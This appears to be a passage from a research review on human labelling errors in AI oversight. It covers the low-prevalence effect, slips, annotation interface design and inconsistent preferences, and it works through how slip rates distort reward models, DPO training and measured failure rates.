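Here d′ measures how well the person tells targets from everything else, and c measures how reluctant the person is to answer "present". Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, c was much higher, while d′ did not reliably change. (Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts in c, so publication bias may have inflated the average.)

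Fleck and Mitroff's averages for the group without the Escape key fit this pattern almost perfectly. Their d′ is about 3.7 at every level of prevalence, while c rises from 0.59 when tools were common to 1.37 when they were rare. The formulas use only the keys people press, so they can't distinguish a habit of pressing "absent" from a stricter standard of evidence for reporting a tool. The group with the Escape key gave much the same answers at first but then took many of them back, which suggests that habit explains at least part of the rise in c.

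### How much an undo key can recover

The share of misses caused by pressing the wrong key probably depends a good deal on speed. Fleck and Mitroff's participants answered in under three seconds on average. Airport screeners spend about three to five seconds on a bag, while radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Fleck and Mitroff doubt that hurried keypresses explain many of the radiologists' misses. If they are right, an undo key would have done little to help the specialists who missed more cancers during ordinary clinical work.

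How lopsided the answers are should also matter, because a long run of one answer makes pressing its key a habit. How easily people notice the target should matter too. Caruso and colleagues expected simple pictures to encourage more habitual keypresses than complex ones. They found no reliable difference between types of picture, but had too few studies of simple shapes to test the idea properly.

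People may fail to correct a miss even when the target is obvious once found. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024), in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, asked people to find a T among similar-looking Ls. After each answer, people had one second to reverse it. They missed 43.7% of the Ts but reversed their answers on only 1% of trials. Half the displays contained a T, so even if every reversal corrected a miss, people corrected fewer than one miss in twenty. With Fleck and Mitroff's easier pictures, people corrected half of their misses at the same prevalence.

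The interface also determines whether a correction comes in time. Fleck and Mitroff's participants could correct an answer until they gave the next one. A reviewer who marks a harmful chatbot answer as safe can usually change the label later if the tool allows it, but an undo key for an agent's commands works only if the system delays the command or the agent can reverse it.

### Would the same person miss it again?

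Wolfe and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people miss particular targets or miss at random, so they showed every display twice, mixed in among the others. If the display alone determined the misses, people would miss the same targets both times. If misses were purely random, the chance of missing a target both times would be the chance of missing it the first time multiplied by the chance of missing it the second.

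In the displays with 18 letters, people missed 41% of targets on the first showing and 36% on the second. Random misses would put the double misses at about 15%, and misses that depended only on the display would put them at 36%. The actual figure was 20%. Its position between the two extremes is

(0.20 − 0.15) / (0.36 − 0.15) ≈ 0.24

so roughly a quarter of the misses were repeatable. Wolfe and colleagues calculated this separately for each person and got an average of about 20% for these displays, and between 11% and 30% across all the conditions they tested. *Errors in visual search* found almost entirely random misses when targets were clearly visible and more repeatable ones when targets were hard to see.

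A miss can be random without being a slip. Wolfe and colleagues think that people often move their eyes on before they have properly processed everything nearby, and that chance largely determines which letter they skip. A second look would have cut the misses from 41% to 20%, a much larger reduction than people achieved by reversing their answers.

A second look would help the reviewer checking advice about ibuprofen if she had skimmed past the dangerous sentence, but not if she didn't know that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. In that case, a colleague who also didn't know this wouldn't help either.

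The share of harmful outputs that get missed depends heavily on how a developer combines several reviewers' answers. Suppose three reviewers each miss 30% of harmful outputs, independently of one another. If one flag is enough to catch an output, the group misses only 2.7% of them, compared with 21.6% under a majority vote, but it also raises more false alarms. If rarity pushed each reviewer's miss rate above 50%, a majority vote would miss more than a single reviewer does. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) notes that earlier research attributes the effect of rarity to systematic bias, which averaging does not remove.

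### Making people look for each thing

A second look only helps if people search again. One set of experiments on this problem imitated the work of radiologists, who look for a suspected disease but should also report anything else that seems wrong. People memorised three specific pictures and three categories, such as animals or cars, and searched displays for any of the six. The pictures stood for the suspected disease and the categories for unexpected findings.

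People missed about 30% of the category targets. Reminding them of the categories every ten displays made no difference. When they were asked separate questions about the pictures and the categories, they still missed 35% of the category targets. They answered the category question in about a second, so they can't have searched very hard.

Only a full checklist clearly helped. It listed all six targets beside the display, and people had to click "yes" or "no" for each before they could submit an answer. Misses in the categories fell to about 18%, but each display took about 8.5 seconds, compared with a little over three for the version with two questions. The comparison is imperfect because each version had only about a dozen participants. Targets also appeared in at least 70% of displays in the checklist version instead of 50%, which alone may have reduced the misses somewhat.

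Slips can't explain most of these misses. Half the displays in the earlier versions contained a target, so people had little chance to form a habit of answering "absent", and they missed far fewer of the memorised pictures than of the targets defined by category. They also understood the categories, since they classified objects correctly 98% of the time when a red box marked them. The checklist probably worked for much the same reason that re-entry reduced wrong-patient orders.

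### What this predicts for reviewers of AI outputs

If these results carry over, reviewers will miss a larger share of harmful AI outputs when nearly all outputs are harmless. An undo key should help most with short, obviously harmful outputs that reviewers judge in a second or two. If the harm is one wrong dose in a page of sound advice, most reviewers who miss it will not realize they have, so a second reader or a checklist would probably help more.

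The effect may be smaller among reviewers of AI outputs than in the laboratory, because reviewers seldom learn whether each answer was right. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity shifts people's answers more when they get this feedback. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), 803 users of an image-labelling app judged whether skin marks were melanomas or moles. With feedback, they missed more melanomas when 20% of the images showed one than when 50% did. Without feedback, the difference was slightly in the opposite direction, but not significant. Feedback isn't essential to the effect, though, since Fleck and Mitroff found a large one without it.

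Reading also differs from searching a picture. It may be closer to comparing two faces to check an identity, because the person has to judge what is in plain view. The evidence on face comparison conflicts. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes a study in which people missed nearly 50% of mismatched pairs when these made up a tenth of all pairs, and 25% when they made up half. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites two other studies that found no significant difference.

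There is little evidence on this question from reviews of AI outputs. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The study didn't compare rare errors with common ones, so it can't show whether reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare. It also doesn't show whether any physician noticed an error and approved the message anyway.

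Researchers still need to test this prediction. They could show reviewers the same harmful answers at 50% and at 2% prevalence, let half of the reviewers change their last response, and repeat some answers to see which misses recur. At 2%, each reviewer would have to read 1,000 answers to see 20 harmful ones. Fleck and Mitroff's participants viewed that many displays in about an hour, but reading 1,000 answers at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours.

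## How does the annotation interface change the labels people give?

Whether a tweet counts as hate speech is more a matter of opinion than whether a picture contains a hammer. Survey researchers have known for decades that the wording and order of questions affect people's answers, especially about opinions. Labelling text is much like filling in a survey, so changing the interface may well change the labels even if nobody presses a wrong key.

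### One screen or two

Researchers can test whether the interface changes labels by giving people the same material on different screens. For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets and randomly assigned each person to one of five designs. Everyone read the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, and a tweet could be both, either or neither. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets, and each tweet received labels from three people in each design.

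| Design | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that developers use this design most often, because it takes the fewest clicks. In the last two designs, people applied each label more often on their first pass through the tweets than on their second, though the difference was small for hate speech.

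An earlier experiment by members of the same group found a larger effect of order. People labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Beck (2025) summarizes this work in *Improving Annotation Quality* and reports that people also became slightly less likely to apply either label as they went through the task. They may have been getting tired or used to rude tweets.

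Ordinary slips can't explain the results for the single screen. If people sometimes hit the wrong button whichever answer they meant, their errors would pull every share towards 50%. But the single screen lowered the share of hate speech, which was already below 30% with two screens per tweet. Such slips would also have too small an effect. If 58.8% of tweets are offensive, a slip rate of one in fifty lowers the recorded share by less than half a percentage point, whereas the single screen lowered it by about seven points.

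The single screen may have caused lapses, though. A tweet that was both hateful and offensive needed two ticks, and someone who ticked only "hate speech" may have forgotten the second box. Or they may have settled for one tick to save effort, which survey researchers call satisficing. Seeing the two categories side by side may also have made people think harder about the difference and decide that the tweet fitted only one. Kern and colleagues discuss the last two explanations and acknowledge that they can't separate them with their data.

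They also trained copies of BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each design and tested them on 750 held-back tweets. They measured agreement between the models on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. On offensive language, models trained on the four designs with separate questions agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90, but the model trained on single-screen labels agreed with them at only 0.68 to 0.75. There was no such gap for hate speech.

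The design had a modest effect on the models' accuracy. On test labels from all five designs, accuracy ranged from 77% to 80% for offensive language and from 68% to 70% for hate speech (averaging the accuracy on tweets with and without the label). Models were also no more accurate on test labels from the design they were trained on than on labels from the others. So the design affected which tweets a model flagged, but the models don't seem to have learned a separate idea of offensiveness from each design.

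### Same values, different preferences

We don't know what the people labelling tweets really thought of each one. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided this problem by telling people what to value. Participants learned a driving game in which a van loses one point for every move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then watched pairs of short clips and chose the path they preferred. The researchers kept the points the same and varied what people saw, how they were trained or the question they were asked.

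Even with fixed points, there is more than one reasonable way to compare two clips. Suppose van 1 makes three moves away from the destination and picks up a coin, scoring −2 points, while van 2 makes three moves towards the destination and scores −3. Van 1 did better on the points in the clip, which the researchers call partial return. But van 1 now needs six more moves than van 2 to reach the destination. Its regret, the points it has given up compared with perfect driving, is 5, while van 2's is 0.

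Developers usually assume that people choose between two clips with the probability

P(choose 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S₁ − S₂))

where S is the score that people are using. If S is partial return, 73% of people should choose van 1. If S is regret with a minus sign in front, fewer than 1% should. (In practice researchers also scale S to fit the data.) A developer has to assume one kind of score in order to work backwards from people's choices to their values, and the wrong assumption can teach a reward model the wrong values.

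The first experiment showed one group each clip's partial return and another group its regret, without telling either group to use the score. Both groups' labels shifted clearly towards the score they saw, compared with those of a group that saw neither. A real labelling tool couldn't show these scores, because calculating them requires the values that developers are trying to learn. Teaching people to use one of the scores also shifted their labels towards it, with ten people in each group. When people trained on one game and then judged another, the training in partial return carried over but the training in regret did not, perhaps because working out regret is tiring.

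Changing only the question had much smaller effects. A control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had nine people, and only the question about immediate outcomes produced a statistically significant shift. In a follow-up game that involved chance, a question meant to steer people towards a third kind of score significantly shifted them towards regret instead. Designers evidently can't assume people will read a question as intended.

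These shifts are changed judgments. People knew the same values but applied them differently. Each person saw the same question throughout, so they had little chance to make the mode error of answering an earlier question instead of the current one. Reward models usually learned better from the shifted preferences, but not always. People trained in partial return followed it closely, yet reward models that assumed partial return learned worse from their choices than from the control group's.

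Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the distinction matters little when people compare single chatbot answers, because the different scores then mostly coincide. It should matter more for AI agents. A reviewer comparing two half-finished coding jobs might prefer the one that passes more tests so far or the one with the sounder approach, and the wording of the question on the screen could influence which they choose.

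### Breaking up long answers

Comparing two long answers is hard partly because the reader has to find where they differ. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, built a tool that helps with this. It uses GPT-4 to split both answers into short claims, shows the less relevant ones in paler text, and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. For the ibuprofen question, a line might connect the claim that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure with the claim that the combination is fine. The reader can still see the full answers.

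In a test, 160 people each made five comparisons with the tool and five with a plain side-by-side view. With the tool, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 66.3%, and each comparison took an average of 18 seconds longer. At that rate, each additional accurate label takes more than six minutes of extra work.

"Accurate" here means that the answer matched a label in a dataset Anthropic had collected from other people. Guessing would score 50%, so even with the tool, participants agreed only moderately with the original labellers. A higher score may therefore mean that participants' judgment was better or just more conventional.

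Slips probably don't explain the gain. A wrong click can turn a mismatch into a match as well as the reverse, so this kind of accuracy falls only slowly as slips increase. Slips could account for the whole difference only if people using the plain view clicked the wrong answer about one time in seven and people using the tool never did. The gain also rose to 6.4 points when Shi and colleagues left out people who were fully certain of their answers. This suggests that the tool changed people's judgments, although the extra time may have helped too.

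The interface could also make people's labels worse. GPT-4 writes the claims and another model determines which ones stand out, so errors by either could push many reviewers in the same direction. Shi and colleagues recognize this risk and report that people's answers became more alike. One participant warned that it was easy to analyze the claims without reading the whole text. The test used only ten questions, none requiring specialist knowledge, so it can't show whether the tool would help a reviewer who knows little about ibuprofen.

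New features can also coincide with less agreement. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), six trained reviewers who had spent six months choosing the best of five summaries tried a new interface. It let them highlight words across the texts and asked them to rank as many of the best summaries as they liked. Agreement on the best summary fell from 0.59 to 0.46 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), then recovered to 0.52 over the last hundred annotations. Highlighting may not have caused the drop, because the tool was unfamiliar and the ranking task was harder. All six reviewers said highlighting was useful, but one of them had never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that reviewers may have felt they had to praise the tool to keep their jobs.

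### When disagreeing takes more work

Reviewers increasingly check labels that an AI has suggested instead of starting from scratch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied how the effort of rejecting a suggestion affects these checks. They showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers wrote the suggestions to control the errors, but presented them as figures an AI had extracted. Some participants only had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect. Others also had to type the right figure whenever they chose "incorrect".

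People who had to type a figure accepted more of the wrong suggestions, as Beck and colleagues had predicted, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who only had to click, and a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants showed no effect on accuracy. Beck and colleagues' abstract emphasizes the wrong suggestions that people accepted, which makes the typing requirement sound more harmful than it was overall.

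Saving effort alone doesn't explain the results well, though people probably avoided some typing. Beck and colleagues scored seven of the tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion, so an accuracy of 66% is only possible if people's rejections were right more often than wrong. If people had skipped some rejections at random to save work, their accuracy would have fallen.

So the requirement must have discouraged unjustified rejections in particular. People who were unsure may have just accepted the AI's answer. Others may have looked for the right figure, found that the AI already had it, and changed their judgment. The requirement might also have caught some slips, because a person who clicked "incorrect" by accident would have had to type a figure, while nothing similar would have alerted someone who clicked "correct" by accident.

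Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In safety work, accepting a harmful answer is usually worse than rejecting a harmless one. A reviewer who must write an explanation every time she marks an answer as harmful has a reason to let doubtful answers pass.

The typing that reduced wrong-patient orders in hospitals was required before every order, whereas Beck and colleagues' participants could avoid typing by agreeing with the AI. This suggests that a labelling tool should require the same effort for both answers, or more for the riskier one. Beck and colleagues propose another solution, in which one group judges the suggestions and a second group corrects the rejected ones.

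The kind of error affected how many people caught much more than the typing did. People caught 82% of suggestions with a wrong digit or similar misspelling, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. The buttons were the same for every kind of error, so most of the misses in this last group must have been mistakes rather than slips. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

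### More information or a better layout?

If most errors come from not knowing enough, giving reviewers more information should help more than rearranging the screen. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) compared three set-ups for human labelling, used while building reward models at Skywork AI. In the simplest, reviewers saw only the conversation and the two answers. The second added notes, initially written by an AI, on the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what users would want from an answer, and how to judge that pair. In the third, reviewers also followed a detailed protocol and used tools such as search engines and AI assistants. They had to search when a choice depended on facts and have an AI run any code whose correctness was in question.

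Liu and colleagues added the labels from each set-up to the same starting data and trained a reward model on each combination. Without any of these labels, the model had an average benchmark score of 71.0. The simplest set-up raised the score by 0.4 points, the notes by 1.1 and the full protocol by 3.2.

The smaller gains are hard to interpret because the reviewers, who were the same in all three set-ups, labelled different examples in each. Models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the comparison, so the examples could easily explain the gain of 0.4, but the gain of 3.2 is too large to explain this way.

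This is still not purely an effect of interface design, because the set-ups differed in what reviewers could find out as well as in how their screens looked. The full protocol most likely improved people's judgments. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure could learn this from a search engine, while clearer buttons would only help her enter her intended answer, which would still be wrong.

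### When there is no preference to record

Better screens and information help only if reviewers have a preference or can form one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that reviewers often have none. People answer survey questions even when they have no opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. In a 1964 study of public opinion, people's answers to some political questions bore little relation to their earlier answers.

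To look for the same problem in AI training data, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of AI answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 of these (57%) to non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real preference. One person said "Hello" to a chatbot, got a friendly one-line greeting back, and rated this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

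They classed another 14 cases (32%) as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one person rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 points and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four of the remaining cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

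These percentages cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't mean that 57% of all labels are empty. The classification also has no category for slips. It depends heavily on the content of the exchange. People have little reason for a strong preference about a greeting, so conflicting ratings of a greeting count as non-attitudes. Accidentally entering 10 instead of 100 would be counted the same way.

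The same doubt applies to the most striking example from PluriHarms, a second dataset in which people rated how harmful various prompts were. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a nearly identical request worded differently. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the person reacted to the wording. But the person could also have made a mode error by briefly forgetting which end of the scale meant "harmful". The authors note that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, which is good evidence against general carelessness but not against slips, since attentive people also make them.

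Whatever their cause, inconsistent ratings can affect safety decisions. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent raters from the PluriHarms data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Some of this difference may come from the scale itself, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

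The argument limits what interface design can achieve, since no layout can supply a preference that a person doesn't have. But by Ghafouri and colleagues' count, that limit applies to only a little over half of the inconsistent ratings. They recommend better-designed questions for constructed preferences, and fixing the tool or screening the reviewers when people are confused about the task. Those two groups make up 18 of the 44 cases.

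One recommendation is to discard labels that reflect non-attitudes, or give them less weight. A tool could make these labels easier to find by letting people say that they have no preference. Survey answers change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option, and participants in the driving game could answer "can't tell". The eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work has no such option, so reviewers have to state a preference even when they don't have one.

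### Counting misclicks

These studies mainly report shares of labels, rates of agreement and model scores. None reports how often people click the wrong answer on a large preference-labelling platform.

Counting reversed labels is a poor substitute for measuring slips directly. Liu and colleagues' quality checks rejected about 14 million of the 40 million preference pairs they gathered, mostly from public datasets. When they swapped the "better" and "worse" answers in pairs from the rejected set and added these to the training data, their best model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels therefore seem to have been reversed, as they would be if annotators had slipped. But AI models produced many of those labels, so their errors can't all be counted as misclicks.

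Gooding and colleagues' interface logs how often reviewers change their first choice before they submit. The number of changes was related to how well reviewers agreed with one another, which Gooding and colleagues take as a sign that changes reflect uncertainty. Some changes may also be corrected slips, and the timing of each change could help identify them, as it did in the hospital logs.

If a platform hasn't measured its slip rate, developers have to assume one. Early work on learning from preferences, for example, assumed that 10% of responses were random.

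## What does a slip rate do to a trained model or a measured failure rate?

The assumption that 10% of responses are random comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. Contractors took an average of three to five seconds per comparison. The 10% was a modelling choice, and they give no measurement to support it, but their reason for it applies to reward models in general.

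### From scores to choices

Most reward models use the same formula for people's choices as the driving-game experiments. It is called the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If d is the gap between the scores of answers A and B, the probability p of choosing A is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

The predicted probability that a person chooses A is 50% when the score gap is 0 and 99.3% when it is 5. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to chess ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another. Training a reward model means adjusting its scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

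The formula leaves no room for slips. If A is far better than B, the predicted chance of B is practically zero, yet a reviewer can press 2 by accident however dangerous B is. Suppose she hits the opposite key with probability ε, whichever answer she meant. The log then shows A if she meant A and pressed correctly, or if she meant B and slipped:

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use this formula for labels randomly reversed for any reason. At a slip rate of 5%, an answer that 99% of people prefer gets an expected 94.1% of the recorded choices, and no answer's expected share can exceed 95%.

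Christiano and colleagues assumed that people respond at random 10% of the time. Half of those random responses match the intended answer by luck, so 5% of all responses are wrong, which is the same slip rate. They reasoned that people make errors at a constant rate, which does not fall to zero when one clip is obviously better.

Ignoring slips can distort training. Each label adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. If the model has learned a gap of 10 between the scores of two answers, one slip adds a penalty of 10. Christiano and colleagues assume a 5% chance of pressing the wrong key, which reduces that penalty to about 3. Without this adjustment, a few slips on obvious pairs push the scores towards each other. They say the adjustment helped in early experiments, but their published tests remove only other parts of the method.

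Christiano and colleagues also compared human labels with labels from a program that always chose the clip with more points. On the Atari games, 40% fewer labels from the program often worked about as well as the human labels. Slips may explain part of that difference, but the researchers also mention inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace of their work.

### More labels and smaller gaps

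When two answers are nearly tied, slips mainly waste labels. If 55% of people prefer A, a 5% slip rate lowers the recorded share to 54.5%. The lead over an even split has shrunk from 5 points to 4.5, which is a factor of 1 − 2ε. Random variation in a share falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the smaller lead equally reliably takes

1 / (1 − 2ε)²

times as many labels. That is 1.23 times as many at a slip rate of 5%, and 2.8 times at 20%. Chowdhury and colleagues arrive at the same factor for the training method they propose. If slip rates in two-button comparisons lie between one in a thousand and one in fifty, as the evidence from other fields suggests, the extra cost is between 0.4% and 9%. A developer can simply buy that many more labels.

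If a reward model ignores slips, more labels do not help with comparisons where one answer is clearly better. At a slip rate of 5%, the better answer's recorded share can average at most 95%, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.94. The model can't learn a larger gap from that comparison, however many people label it.

| True gap | People who prefer the better answer | Gap learned with 1% slips | Gap learned with 5% slips |
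|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2.82 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 4.08 | 2.82 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 4.59 | 2.94 |

The better answer still gets the higher score in every row, so a developer who only wants to rank answers loses little. But training a language model also involves trading one quality against another. Suppose people slightly like a change of style, which adds half a point, but the change leads to a dangerous answer one time in ten. If a dangerous answer scores 10 points lower, the danger lowers the average score by about a point, which outweighs the gain. With the score gaps learned at a 5% slip rate, the danger lowers the average by only about 0.3 points and the style still adds over 0.4, so training would favour the new style.

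This is the worst case. A reward model scores each answer from its text, so it can also learn large gaps indirectly. If A beats B by 2 points and B beats C by 2, A should beat C by 4. Slips in direct comparisons of A and C will still lower the estimated gap.

### Estimating ε

To correct for slips, a developer needs some idea of how common they are. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes reviewers as people who give their real preference most of the time and otherwise choose at random, much as Christiano and colleagues did. The paper cites reports of more than 20% noise in many preference datasets, though these figures probably include a lot of sincere disagreement.

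Having an expert check a reviewer's labels is an inefficient way to judge her reliability. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that, even under ideal conditions, the expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per reviewer on three of the four datasets they examined. Many pairs in those datasets are so close that a careful reviewer's labels are similar to random ones.

They propose showing reviewers some pairs twice instead. If a reviewer means to give the same answer both times and slips independently, her two labels will differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε), or 9.5% at a slip rate of 5%. Differences in taste between people don't affect this figure, but changes of mind do. The conflicting ratings of identical chatbot answers showed that people often change their minds.

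Clear-cut pairs reduce that problem. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) selected the pairs that a reward model predicted with the most confidence. In most of six human-preference datasets, the model's predictions for the most confident tenth of pairs matched the human label more than 90% of the time. Slips and careless answers together therefore probably affected fewer than one in ten labels on easy pairs in those datasets. This is a loose upper limit, and it doesn't separate slips from random answers by bored reviewers.

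### When almost everything is harmless

Slips can do much more damage when developers want to count rare failures. Suppose reviewers check 100,000 chatbot answers, 100 of them harmful, and accidentally mislabel 1% of the harmful answers and 1% of the harmless ones. They flag 99 harmful answers and 999 harmless ones. About ten in every eleven flags are false, so the measured failure rate is 1.1% instead of 0.1%. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had to label a test set of this kind to measure a filter that rarely failed.

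A developer who knows the slip rate can subtract its effect by solving the earlier formula for p:

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

This gives the right answer on average only if the assumed ε is almost exactly right. If the developer assumes 1% and the true slip rate is 1.1%, the corrected failure rate is 0.2%, twice the real one. If the true slip rate is 0.9%, the corrected figure is slightly below zero. Nobody has measured reviewers' slip rates anywhere near that precisely.

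Having three people label every answer and taking the majority works better. A harmless answer then gets a flag only if at least two reviewers slip on it, which happens with probability

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³

At a slip rate of 1%, this is about 0.03%, which leaves about 30 false flags. Reviewers find nearly all of the harmful answers, but the developer has to pay for 200,000 more labels.

It would take far fewer labels to send only the flagged answers to two more people and keep a flag if either of them agrees. This adds about 2,200 labels and leaves about 20 false flags and 99 true ones. But nobody rechecks harmful answers that the first reviewer marked as safe, so symmetric slips of 1% mean losing one harmful answer in a hundred.

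In practice the losses could be much larger, because when almost every answer is safe, reviewers are unlikely to slip at the same rate on harmful and safe answers. In Fleck and Mitroff's search for rare tools, participants slipped about 17% of the time when a tool was present and 0.06% of the time when it was not. At those rates, reviewers would miss 17 of the 100 harmful answers and flag about 60 harmless ones. The measured failure rate would be 0.14%, which looks close to the true 0.1%. If a second check of the flagged answers then removed nearly all the false flags, the developer would report too few failures.

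### Errors that reviewers share

The figure of 30 false flags assumes that reviewers slip independently, but a confusing layout can make them slip on the same items. Suppose the buttons move down the screen when an answer is very long, so that reviewers slip half the time on the longest 2% of answers and never on the others. The average slip rate is still 1%, but a majority vote of three reviewers now produces about 999 false flags, the same as a single reviewer, because the majority is wrong half the time when each reviewer is. If the layout instead made reviewers slip 10% of the time on a tenth of the answers and never on the rest, three reviewers would leave about 280 false flags.

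An average slip rate is a poor guide to how well majority voting will work unless the developer also knows whether the slips cluster on particular items. The developer could check for clustering by collecting a few repeated labels per item, and could remove its cause by fixing the layout.

Slips towards one key cause a different problem in comparisons. Suppose a developer tests a new chatbot against an old one, always showing the new one's answer on the left. Reviewers press 1 to choose the left answer and 2 to choose the right. When they mean to press 2, they press 1 by habit 5% of the time, and they never make the opposite error. If the two chatbots are equally good, the new one will win 52.5% of the comparisons. More labels would only make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

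Putting each answer on a random side fixes this. The habit then helps each chatbot equally often, so the bias becomes ordinary noise with an average slip rate of 2.5%. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for training in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. If errors depend only on which side has the better answer, randomly swapping the sides in the data makes one-sided errors equivalent to symmetric ones.

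That condition fails when the new chatbot is always on the left, because any error that favours the left then also favours the new chatbot's way of writing, which a reward model can learn to recognise. The labelling tool needs to randomise the sides before reviewers see the answers, because swapping them after labelling can't undo the bias.

### Labelling ten images a second

If errors are independent and predictable enough, it can make sense to accept many more of them. *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (2016), by Ranjay Krishna and colleagues, describes an extreme case. Workers watched a stream of images, each shown for a tenth of a second, and pressed a key when they saw the kind of object they were looking for. Several more images had gone by before a worker reacted, so the image on screen at the keypress was usually the wrong one.

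The researchers therefore treated each keypress as evidence about several recent images. They used the typical delay between seeing an object and pressing the key to calculate how likely each image was to have caused the press. Each worker saw the images in a different random order, so a picture of a dog might come just before a chair for one worker and just before a bus for another. The chair and the bus would each receive a little false evidence, while the dog would receive correct evidence from every worker.

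This method labelled images up to about ten times faster than a majority vote of three careful workers. Its selections were correct about as often as the majority vote's, but it missed more of the images it should have selected. Krishna and colleagues found it poorly suited to spotting rare anomalies.

That is a serious limitation for oversight, because a safety reviewer may be looking for the only dangerous answer in a thousand. Missing some dogs does little harm to someone who wants a large collection of dog pictures. People also can't read a chatbot answer in a tenth of a second. The random order is more useful for labelling tools, because it keeps errors from piling up on the same items.

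### Training on labels that may be wrong

Developers can also change how a model learns from its labels. Much of the research on this concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely the model has become to write it since DPO training began. It then puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula, so slips affect DPO much as they affect a reward model trained with that formula.

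Let L be the usual training penalty for a recorded label and L′ the penalty if the label were reversed. Two early corrections use an assumed slip rate. One hedges every label:

(1 − ε)L + εL′

The other subtracts the effect of the expected slips:

[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)

Subtraction produces, on average, the same penalty as correct labels would. Chowdhury and colleagues tested hedging and subtraction by reversing 40% of the labels in a task where a model had to write positive film reviews. The average score was 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 after the reversals. Hedging lowered it further, to 0.83, while subtraction brought it back to 0.99. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers had removed close comparisons and the reversals were completely random.

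Nishimori and colleagues do not need to know the slip rate ε because they choose penalties for which L + L′ equals a constant K, where L is the penalty under the intended label and L′ is the penalty under the reversed label. With random slips, the average penalty becomes (1 − 2ε)L + εK, which is lowest for the same model as it would be without slips. No single label can add a penalty above K, so a slip on an obvious pair has limited influence. Their theory guarantees the correct order of the answers but not the size of the gaps between them.

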